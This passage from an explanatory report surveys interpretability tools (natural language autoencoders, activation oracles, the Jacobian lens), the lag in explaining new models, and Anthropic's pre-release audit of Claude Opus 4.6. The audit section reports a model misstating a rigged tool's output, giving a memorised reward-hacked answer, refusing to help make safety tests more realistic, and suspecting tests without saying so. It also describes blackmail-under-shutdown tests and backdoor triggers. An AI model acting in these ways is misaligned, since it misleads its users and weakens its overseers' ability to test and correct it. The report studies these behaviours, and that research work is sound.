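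In one test, the judge compared the explanation of an activation with explanations of activations from other conversations. The right explanation produced the closer match in all 320 comparisons. In another test, each alternative was a copy of the right explanation with one claim changed to something false. The original won only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test had 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the result is about 1.5 standard errors above chance.

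Denamganaï attributes the difference to the training objective, which does not require an explanation to rule out a similar but false one. A human reader would be in a worse position than the judge, which could compare each text with the real activation. The test is small, however, and treats the NLA's own explanation as true, though that explanation may also contain errors. It also covers only claims about the conversation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the related objection that a claim's effect on the reconstruction can differ from the model's sensitivity to whether the claim is true.

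Šekrst and Geld contrast NLAs with the swap of Texas for California, where the original model's behaviour could have proved the researchers' explanation wrong. The reconstruction score is a weaker test, because the reconstructor learns alongside the verbalizer and can adapt to its mistakes. NLA users can still run the stronger kind of test, as in the rhyme experiment, but doing so takes extra work for every claim.

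### Evidence that the text is partly right

Some NLA explanations have led researchers to facts they could confirm without the NLA. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from slight cues. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

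In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and used that figure instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this account. Anthropic also uses NLAs to examine models before release. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that automated auditors found a hidden motive in a deliberately misaligned model in 12–15% of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3% without them.

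Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for knowledge that a model has but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. It almost always did better reading NLA descriptions of its own activations than reading the original text. This suggests that the activations contained information the model could not use to answer directly. However, the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, is also a language model and may have drawn some of the conclusions itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the advantage may apply mainly to weaker models.

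The same study shows that a better reconstruction doesn't always mean a more useful explanation. All the researchers' measures improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing a book's period or the method used to answer a maths problem. A short final stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the explanations substantially more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing used these rewards throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged, presumably because vague claims are less likely to be false. The rewards also depend on claims that a judge can check, so they don't directly teach the verbalizer to be right about the model's reasoning.

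### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" To train one, researchers need activations for which they already know the answer. For example, they might tell a model to discuss quantum mechanics, record an activation from the conversation that follows, and train the oracle to say what the assistant is doing.

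An oracle is convenient when someone knows what to ask, but nobody investigating the sudden switch to Russian would have known to ask whether the model thought the user was a Russian speaker. Unlike an NLA, an oracle is also given a question that can suggest an answer. If researchers ask whether a model suspects the user of lying, the oracle can give a plausible reply without relying on the activation.

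Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by about 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up story about memorable brand names. The researchers trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, so better-trained oracles may be more reliable. Starting from an NLA's verbalizer produced better oracles than starting from the unprepared model, but first training the model to recover the words before an activation took less compute and often worked about as well.

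An activation oracle is much like the reporter in the vault example, and it too could learn to say what a person would conclude. NLAs aren't trained on human answers about the model's state, but their warm start uses another model's guesses, so they only partly avoid the problem.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens does not train a model to write descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the question of how a small change in an activation would affect what the model says. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. For each layer, they calculate

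J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)

where h(layer, t) is the residual stream at that layer and word position t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers many pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, they then calculate

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the table the model uses to turn its final state into a score for every token. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities form the reading.

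As a simplified example, suppose an activation is a single number and the lens tracks only the score for "spider". In three contexts, raising the activation by 0.01 changes the score by +0.03, +0.01 and −0.01, so the slopes are 3, 1 and −1, and their average is 1. An activation of 4 then adds 4 to the score for "spider". If the slopes were 3, 0 and −3, their average would be 0 and the lens would show nothing, even though the activation strongly affects the score in two of the three contexts. The lens therefore shows general tendencies to say a word and leaves out effects that depend on one context.

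Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They show that the lens favours "coherent" directions, roughly those along which small changes grow consistently as they pass through the network. In their experiments, changing a feature's coherence changed the lens's response to it as they predicted. The lens can therefore miss a feature the model relies on because the feature's effects vary too much between contexts.

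### What the lens can show

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

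The lens can also show the order of the steps in a calculation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 gave only the answer, 49, but the lens's top reading at successive depths was 21, then 42, then 49.

Some readings contain judgments about the world. In one conversation, a user said they had taken the painkiller Tylenol and the pain had all gone. If the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" before the user had finished the message. For a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safe". When the researchers started the model's reply with a false statement, such as the wrong capital for a country, words such as "false" were common in the readings. In nearly all of these cases the model also corrected itself or stopped, so people could usually have spotted the problem from its output. The readings resemble those of a truth probe that needs no labels, but the researchers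 didn't test how accurately they separate true statements from false ones.

### A small part of the activity

Each token has its own lens direction. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

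This small part has a large effect on some tasks. The researchers represented each concept by the average activation that went with it, and split this activation into a J-space part and the rest. When they swapped one unstated intermediate concept for another using only the J-space part, the model's answer changed as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which contained most of the variance, worked in 28%. When they also prevented the rest from changing the concept's J-space part in later layers, the success rate fell to 6%.

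The researchers then suppressed the J-space by removing the ten most active lens directions at every position, over a range of layers. Under the strongest suppression, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell from almost perfect to near zero. Sonnet 4.5 also became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. It was still fluent and could still answer multiple-choice questions, recognise the sentiment of a text and find answers in a passage. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, probably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

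A more targeted experiment used a passage in Spanish. After the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Apparently it used another representation of the language for writing. The lens showed what the model would report, but only part of what guided its behaviour.

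Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, through which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on that comparison, and the results above don't depend on it.

### Where the readings fall short

The lens can name only concepts that fit into a single token. It shows "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and it may miss concepts that are spread over many words. It also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. A list containing "Paris", "capital" and "France" doesn't reveal whether the model treats "Paris is the capital of France" as true, false or an open question. An NLA can generate a full sentence about this, but the sentence may be false.

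In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's readings are mostly meaningless. Either those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or they hold such content in a form the lens cannot read. Even in later layers, some readings make no sense to people. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately. One sign is that in some layers, certain sparse autoencoder features affected the next layer more strongly than the lens directions did.

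NLAs have different limitations. The original method reads only one layer, although Bazzani and Mossing's version reads many. The original method produces about 500 tokens of explanation for each activation, which makes it impractical for transcripts longer than around 10,000 tokens. A score of 0.6–0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows how much of that matters.

### When part of a world model has no words

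Both methods depend on language, but a model may represent something without being able to describe it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it. The researchers don't know whether an NLA would find the trigger.

Gurnee and colleagues found a milder case. To break lines in the right place, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. Claude broke lines correctly when it continued a passage, but no numbers appeared in the lens. They did appear when it was asked for the length of a line, which it gave correctly. While continuing the passage, the model had used the count without putting it into the J-space, so someone relying on the lens would have concluded that it wasn't counting.

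Words can also be too coarse. A phrase such as "an elongated orbit" would omit most of what a probe could recover about a planet's ellipse from one of the orbit networks. AlphaZero's bishop detour has no name. A verbalizer might describe such a concept in several sentences, but only with suitable words that readers understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that NLAs cannot show the geometry of a model's representations or the algorithms it carries out.

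Both methods can provide the second grade of understanding, a reading of one internal state, soon after a model is trained. The lens needs only one table per layer, and the main training stage of an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors. Unlike a probe, they can reveal something nobody thought to look for, but a probe is easier to test because it yields one claim at a time.

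Swapping a spider for an ant partly meets the third grade, because it allows a prediction about one answer. The text by itself has done less well at prediction. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Neither the swap nor the text reaches the fourth grade, because a plan missing from the text may still be in the model.

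## How far explanation has lagged behind construction, and why new systems resist it

The Jacobian lens takes little work to apply to a finished model, but the paper that introduced it appeared about nine months after Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models the paper studied. How soon people understand a model also depends on how long it takes to invent the tool, try it, check the results and publish them.

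### From years to months

The table shows when each model became public and when the first substantial explanation of its internal workings appeared, including preprints. Which explanation counts as the first substantial one is partly a matter of judgement.

| Model | Public from | First substantial explanation | Grade reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | September 2014 | March 2020: circuits for curves and cars | 3, for parts of the network | 5½ years |
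| AlphaZero | December 2017 | November 2021: human chess concepts in its activations | 2 | almost 4 years |
| GPT-2 Small | February 2019 | November 2022: how it completes sentences like the one about Mary and John | 3, for one behaviour | over 3½ years |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2024: dictionary with 16 million entries | 1 | 15 months |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | May 2024: dictionaries with up to 34 million entries | 1, with some interventions | under 3 months |
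| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | March 2025: attribution graphs | 3, for selected prompts | about 5 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | July 2026: Jacobian lens | 2, and part of 3 | about 9 months |

For the lower grades, the delay has shrunk from years to months. Some labels came earlier than the table suggests. Hyperdimensional dates the discovery of InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron to 2017, though that was still three years after the network appeared. The models studied also became more relevant. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, points out that much of the earlier work dealt with models like GPT-2, which were too small for real applications, while people were using Claude 3 Sonnet every day.

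The early delays include the time spent inventing the field, so they overstate how hard those networks were to interpret. The nine months for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also too long in one respect, because Anthropic had examined some of the model's internal features before releasing it. But the table includes only models that someone managed to explain. AlphaFold2, the protein-structure system that earned its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, became famous in 2020. More than five years later, *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* (Robinson, 2026) still reported that there is no easy way to examine what AlphaFold2 learned about protein evolution.

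Nobody has reached the fourth grade for any of these models. In a 2019 comment on Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), Gabriel Goh of OpenAI proposed that a faithful, readable version of a network should be able to replace the original without affecting its accuracy. InceptionV1 has come closest to getting the years of attention this would take, and researchers are still revising their account of it. In 2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reported curve detectors that the original investigators had missed, filling gaps in the set they had described. Two years later, Cammarata reinterpreted the network's most famous neuron. The delay for a complete account is therefore at least twelve years and still growing.

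### Tools that have to be made again

Explanation lags partly because many tools fit only the model they were made for. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a model from 2019. The transcoder has 49,152 features at each of 12 layers, for a total of 589,824, or 16 times the number of neurons in the model. Because a feature can write to its own layer and every later one, a transcoder of this size needs about 3.4 billion parameters, some 27 times as many as GPT-2 Small's roughly 124 million. It is useless for the next model, because training will have arranged that model's activations differently.

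Probes based on a difference of averages take almost no effort to rebuild for a new model, and neurons are already part of it. This is much of the reason researchers can now produce labels and readings quickly but take longer to trace circuits.

A new design can set researchers back more than a new model of the same design, because it may leave them with no method to reuse. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic turned from image networks to language models in 2021, it first had to develop mathematical foundations and software. Its researchers soon found mechanisms for copying and for continuing a pattern, but most single neurons looked like an incoherent mixture, which held up progress until sparse autoencoders were introduced. Smaller design changes can also make a method incomplete. A modern gated neuron has effects when its value is negative as well as when it is positive, so a researcher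 who collects only the texts that make it most strongly positive will miss half of what it does.

New training methods also make models harder to explain. Attribution graphs work much better on a model that answers in one word than on one trained to reason at length before answering.

### Not knowing what to explain

Researchers studying a new language model don't have a list of its behaviours, let alone of the ones that will cause trouble. For example, nobody tried to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian until it did so. In 2025, Amodei wrote that he expected a single model to contain millions of interacting circuits, of which people had found only a small number by hand. He also thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more. If so, the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most 3% of the total for such a model.

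After researchers find a suspicious conversation, they still have to decide which parts of the model's internal activity matter. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of these concern syntax or word choice and have no bearing on safety.

### Closed weights and early successors

Only people who have a model can examine its weights and activations. OpenAI published GPT-2, so anyone could study it, but the last four rows of the table all report work by the company that built the model. Outsiders have to wait for an open model that is good enough to be worth comparing.

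That wait may be getting shorter. In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam argues that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed considerably. His company has repeated one of its methods on Kimi K3 and a GLM model, both large open models from China, and he considers interpretability's reputation as a science of toy models out of date. *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's claim that his results on neurons hold for Kimi K3. But the podcast's host noted that no open model has undergone reinforcement learning as intensive as that of the leading closed ones, so outsiders can't yet see what that training adds inside a model. Explaining Kimi K3 also wouldn't show a user why Claude gave them a particular answer.

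A model may be superseded soon after it is explained, or even before. Anthropic published its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet about a month before it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared more than six months before the next Haiku. When the lens paper on Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared, that model already had a successor, Sonnet 4.6.

### Is the network immature, or are the tools?

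The causes discussed so far concern the researchers and their circumstances. Early systems may also be inherently harder to understand, because their builders had not yet learned to build them well. Two comparisons from the dispute over neurons help separate these explanations, since each holds one of these two factors roughly constant.

Cammarata could make sense of far more of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2026 than in 2023. The network had not changed in that time, and the increase may be due partly to an easier standard and partly to better tools. So some of the network's apparent disorder probably came from the limitations of the people and programs examining it.

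By contrast, InceptionV1's last layer became readable when Cammarata retrained the network after improving only its architecture, so the old network itself was harder to read than a better-built one. This is one researcher's report on one image network, but it suggests that ordinary design improvements can also make a network easier to read.

Immaturity can also mean that a network has had too little training. Sutter and colleagues found that as training went on, a simpler map was enough to match a network to an algorithm, which suggests that trained networks store the algorithm's steps more plainly. But this does not imply that a newly released model is harder to understand than the same model a year later. Its parameters are fixed when training ends, so any later gain in understanding has to come from the people studying it.

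### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who led interpretability research at OpenAI in 2019, conjectured that models would become harder, then easier, then harder again to understand as they grew more capable. Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah called the description "pretty accurate". In his view, anyone can read simple models, but somewhat stronger ones are harder to read because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones. Models would become easier to read as they formed crisp concepts like those of humans, then harder again around human-level performance, as their concepts stayed crisp but became alien.

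The usual example for the first stretch is linear regression, which might predict the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by one number and its age by another. Someone can read the two numbers and see what each does. But even a simple model can have more than one interpretation. Robinson quotes the statistician Veronika Ročková on factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden variables. Such a model has "infinitely many equivalent solutions", because rotating the hidden variables changes what each appears to mean without changing the fit. The tiny networks of Méloux and colleagues, which computed "exclusive or", could also be interpreted in more than one way.

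In 2019, Olah's evidence for the dip and the rise was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image network. Later results fit this pattern. Truth directions were more consistent in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 than in the 13-billion-parameter version, and Cammarata reports that larger models have narrower neurons.

It is less certain that lack of capacity causes the dip. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has at least as many neurons as features. The retrained InceptionV1 had no more capacity than the original, and its smaller versions did not become muddled, although Olah's account suggests they might. Bad architecture explains these cases better than small size does.

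The researcher Daniel Filan made a different objection when he reviewed Hubinger's post a year or so later. He wrote that image networks appear to use concepts close to ours, but that it is hard to reason confidently about these concepts without knowing how the network constructs them. A search for the image that most activates a neuron can also produce pictures that look like nothing recognizable. A concept can be simple for the system that has it and still be hard to recover from the system's wiring, just as neuroscientists can't identify concepts that humans find easy from a map of the brain. Later circuit and intervention studies answer part of these objections for the cases they cover.

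Evidence about the last stretch of the curve comes mostly from board games. Olah said he could only speculate about where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far stronger than any human, would fall on it. He hoped people could learn its abstractions with effort, with more alien concepts taking more effort. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had roughly that experience. They solved more puzzles afterwards but could not say what the puzzles had in common. Filan noted that Go players had learned a great deal from strong programs by copying their moves, but to his knowledge nothing from looking inside them. Nobody knew whether the programs had learned the mathematics of the late endgame, the one part of Go for which humans have a satisfactory theory.

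A more basic problem is that the curve places each model at a single point. Current language models are far better than most people at some things and worse at others, so one model might have crisp concepts in chemistry, confused ones about seating plans and alien ones in another area. No one has measured the whole curve for a single family of models, so its last stretch is still a guess. Hubinger himself suspected that the final decline applies only to unaided human readers, and that readability might level off or keep rising for people with AI assistance.

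### A century of unexplained steam engines

People have relied before on machines they couldn't explain. Hyperdimensional compares language models to steam engines, which worked long before anyone understood how. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt had made the engine far more efficient by the time Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

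What thermodynamics eventually provided was remarkable. Carnot's reasoning leads to an upper limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with a boiler at 375 kelvin and a condenser at 300 can't do better than 1 − 300/375 = 20%, however cleverly someone arranges the valves. This rules something out for every engine, including those nobody has built yet, with no need to inspect the parts. A law of that kind for trained networks would reach the fourth grade by a route that avoids labelling millions of neurons. Nobody has one for honesty.

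The comparison with steam engines is less comforting in other ways. Their builders understood each valve and piston and lacked only the general theory, while developers of language models lack a general theory and don't understand the parts either. A theory that arrived in 1850 could still improve engines because people were still building them, but findings about one language model's circuits may not carry over to its successor. Hyperdimensional points out that interpretability researchers do have one large advantage over most natural scientists, which is that they can record everything that happens inside a network.

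### Handing the work to AI agents

Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million neuron poles. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 55,000 hours, or 27 years of full-time work. Most users will have abandoned the model long before then. So researchers increasingly use AI systems to interpret neurons and features. OpenAI had GPT-4 describe GPT-2's neurons in 2023, Anthropic used a model to label features, and Tigges and colleagues had agents run experiments on neurons before describing them. Goodfire also has a research agent, priced at $1,000 a month according to the title of a podcast episode.

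Other researchers are trying to reduce how much there is to read. The Anthropic update reports work by Der, Kamath and Thompson on turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, which describe the average of the residual stream over a whole message. If 100 features are active per token, a 500-token answer gives 50,000 activations, and the averaged version gives 100. In one example, a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged one's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. But when a judge model had to match a set of features to one of ten messages, it chose correctly 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, although it preferred the averaged features as a complete description in 77% of comparisons. The researchers present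 these results as preliminary, and they had to train both autoencoders specially for one small Qwen model.

Automating interpretability will shorten the delay in days or months, but it may not help explanation catch up, because developers automate model building too. Suppose explaining a model takes nine months and its successor arrives after six. If AI doubles the speed of both, the explanation takes four and a half months and the successor arrives after three, so the explanation still comes too late. To catch up, interpretability has to speed up by more than model building does. Such a doubling is plausible. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, discusses a study by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.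 Critics replied that METR's public report left out much of the data and that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster.

Someone also has to check the agents' work. A description that predicts when a neuron fires can be tested automatically, as Tigges and colleagues did. An agent's summary of what a million such descriptions mean together is much harder to test, and people who accept it on trust have a report about the model without understanding it.

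### Networks trained to be readable

A developer could also avoid the delay by building a network that people can read from the start. In November 2025, OpenAI published an experiment with weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most connection weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand remained. A neuron with few connections has few causes and effects, so people can trace them.

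The networks learned to predict computer code, and the researchers looked for the smallest part of each network that could still do a given simple task. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark, single or double, that had opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers which kind it is. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end. Across the tasks, such circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

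OpenAI estimated that a weight-sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one with the same abilities. At that ratio, the readable equivalent of a model that cost $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion, about what companies already spend on ordinary frontier models. Larger sparse networks gave a better trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried linking a sparse network to an existing ordinary one, so that people could learn about the ordinary network by studying the sparse one. This method would suit models already in use, if it can be made to work for more than simple behaviours.

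Training a frontier model can take many months. Robinson describes another way to avoid retraining, in which the statistician Bryon Aragam and his colleagues add a small "context module" to a finished model. The module turns what the model has learned into a handful of adjustable controls. Ideally, the control for colour changes only the colour. These controls let people steer a model in terms they understand, but they leave its billions of parameters unchanged, so a behaviour without its own control can go unnoticed.

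In remarks from October 2024 reproduced in Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio doubted that people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks. He hoped instead to break the process by which an AI reaches its answers into interpretable parts.

### Forecasts

Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay he gave his own expectation, saying he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Quoting only the goal makes him sound more confident than he was.

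He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his dates, the reliable scan would arrive three to nine years after the systems that most need it. He proposed restricting exports of AI chips to China, which he believed could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and they could spend part of that lead on interpretability. He thought this could decide whether the scan works in time, although even a two-year lead is shorter than the smallest gap of three years.

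Researchers outside the companies were more pessimistic. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the system correctly explains its internal process in a way humans can understand. Only 20% of those who answered thought this was more likely than not.

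The survey predates attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders, and some respondents might be more hopeful now. But its question is about ordinary users understanding typical choices, which is much harder than a specialist explaining a selected prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a user a wrong explanation of how it had added 36 and 59, and it took a team of researchers to discover the error.

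## What examination before release can show

A developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait years for a full account of it. In the weeks available, researchers look for signs of trouble and try to explain any they find. Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes this work in detail.

### Tools built on an unfinished model

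During training, developers save copies of the model, called snapshots. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 with safety training, several "helpful-only" ones without it, and the final release candidate. Snapshots also reduce the delay in getting tools, because researchers can build them while training continues. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through one snapshot's layers, and checked that it reconstructed the activations of other snapshots about as well.

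The researchers trained another tool on an early snapshot to describe activations in 256 tokens of text, and kept using it on later snapshots. The system card calls this tool an activation oracle, but it doesn't answer questions and seems to be an early form of the NLA that Anthropic presented three months later. The researchers could also draw attribution graphs. Reusing tools this way depends on the snapshots being similar. If the model learns something new late in training, an older dictionary may have no entry for it.

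Most investigations began with behaviour. An AI auditor ran about 2,400 test investigations, and another model summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from training. When a transcript looked odd, researchers asked a narrow question about it, such as whether the model meant to deceive the user. They read the model's internal state with one tool, then looked for a second method that could prove the reading wrong.

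Two other searches started from the model's internal features. In one, researchers monitored features for chosen concepts, including deception and distress, on a sample of training transcripts. In the other, they compared snapshots of the model to find the features whose activity had changed most. For example, features for uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active on tests of whether the model admits that it doesn't know something.

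### Case by case through Opus 4.6

The sudden switches from English to Russian in early snapshots of Opus 4.6 show how readings can help researchers find a cause. One person, awake at three in the morning, wrote that their mother was asleep in the next room. At the word "next", the text tool's output referred to Russian and a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active, before the person had mentioned vodka. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also examined switches to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the tool's output repeatedly included the name of the language the model would switch to and hardly ever included another.

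The readings led researchers to suspect faulty training examples, which they then found. This is the best corroborated case in the audit because the evidence that settled it did not depend on reading activations. The system card describes only the readings, and the faulty data appear in the paper published in May. A stricter test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the switching stops.

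The rigged calculator returned 492, but the model reported 491. Researchers found active features related to deception and suspected a deliberate lie. The attribution graph suggested instead that the answer the model had worked out in advance outweighed the tool's result.

The deception features became active only after the model had written "491". At that point the text tool described the model as about to complete a deceptive response. Researchers also had the model write the user's next message, and it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The model seems to have registered that its report was misleading, but only after making it. The graph shows where the number came from, but not why the model didn't mention the discrepancy, and no method could directly check whether it intended to mislead.

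The case also shows that a truth reading can cover too little of an answer to catch a false claim. The sum was right, and only the claim about what the tool had returned was false. A probe that checked only whether the model represented the sum as true would have found nothing wrong.

In a geometry problem from training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the correct area, 24 cm², but answered 48, which the training process had rewarded by mistake. An attribution graph traced this answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem, and the text tool described the problem as a classic one whose standard answer is 48. The model had apparently memorised 48. Anyone trying to read what it treated as true would have had to choose between the memorised answer and the calculated one.

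In another case, Opus 4.6 refused to help make safety tests more realistic, saying that this would undermine safety testing. More realistic tests would improve safety testing, so researchers wondered whether the model was hiding its real reason. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the user's message before the reply began, which suggests that the model did classify the request as harmful. The researchers found no further sign of concealment where the model gave this reason, but that is weaker evidence, given how incomplete feature dictionaries are.

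The text tool sometimes found knowledge that the model did not mention. A well-known experiment from December 2024 had given Claude instructions from a fictional company, Jones Foods, to play down animal welfare. Opus 4.6 gave an ordinary answer to a prompt in the same format, but the tool's output mentioned Jones Foods and December 2024. Both details fit the experiment, so they were not random guesses. But the tool is a modified copy of Opus 4.6, and it may have recognised the format and supplied the details from its own memory.

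### Suspicion of being tested

Any test of behaviour can mislead, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use and may not mention its suspicion. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

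Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this is by taking readings at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counting the transcript if any reading mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic reports signs of suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never voiced any. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

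With 50 readings per transcript, even a small error rate adds up. If each reading had a 0.3% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the share of transcripts counted would be

1 − 0.997⁵⁰ ≈ 14%

The low figure for real conversations is evidence against this explanation, because the same error rate would have affected them too. Test-like text may still make the NLA more likely to mention tests, whatever the model under study is processing.

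Nobody can directly check whether the model represented a prompt as a possible test, so the researchers looked at whether the count changed as expected. When they pushed the activations towards or away from a direction that represents being tested, the count rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic. The count then fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

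Evidence from outside the company fits these readings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 was less likely than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to mention being evaluated, but better at recognising tests. It mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

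The NLA measure can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, it detected less suspicion than the model's written reasoning contained. Readings at fifty tokens can easily miss the passage where the suspicion appears, and even readings taken right next to such a passage didn't show it. The researchers therefore use the measure to compare tests and don't treat it as the probability that the model suspects it is being tested.

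Anthropic also tested whether suspicion changes Opus 4.6's behaviour by suppressing four directions related to being tested or to fiction. Suppressing one of them, which separates "undergoing testing" from "having a conversation", moderately increased bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from an app's developer. Suppressing the others had much less effect, and the model still almost never blackmailed anyone. The tests may make Opus 4.6 look somewhat safer than it is, or the model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether it is being tested, in which case it would also do this in real use. The experiment doesn't show which interpretation is right. Suppression also left a good deal of unspoken suspicion in place on the blackmail test, so it could not show how a completely unsuspecting model would act.

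### Sonnet 4.5 and the Mythos models

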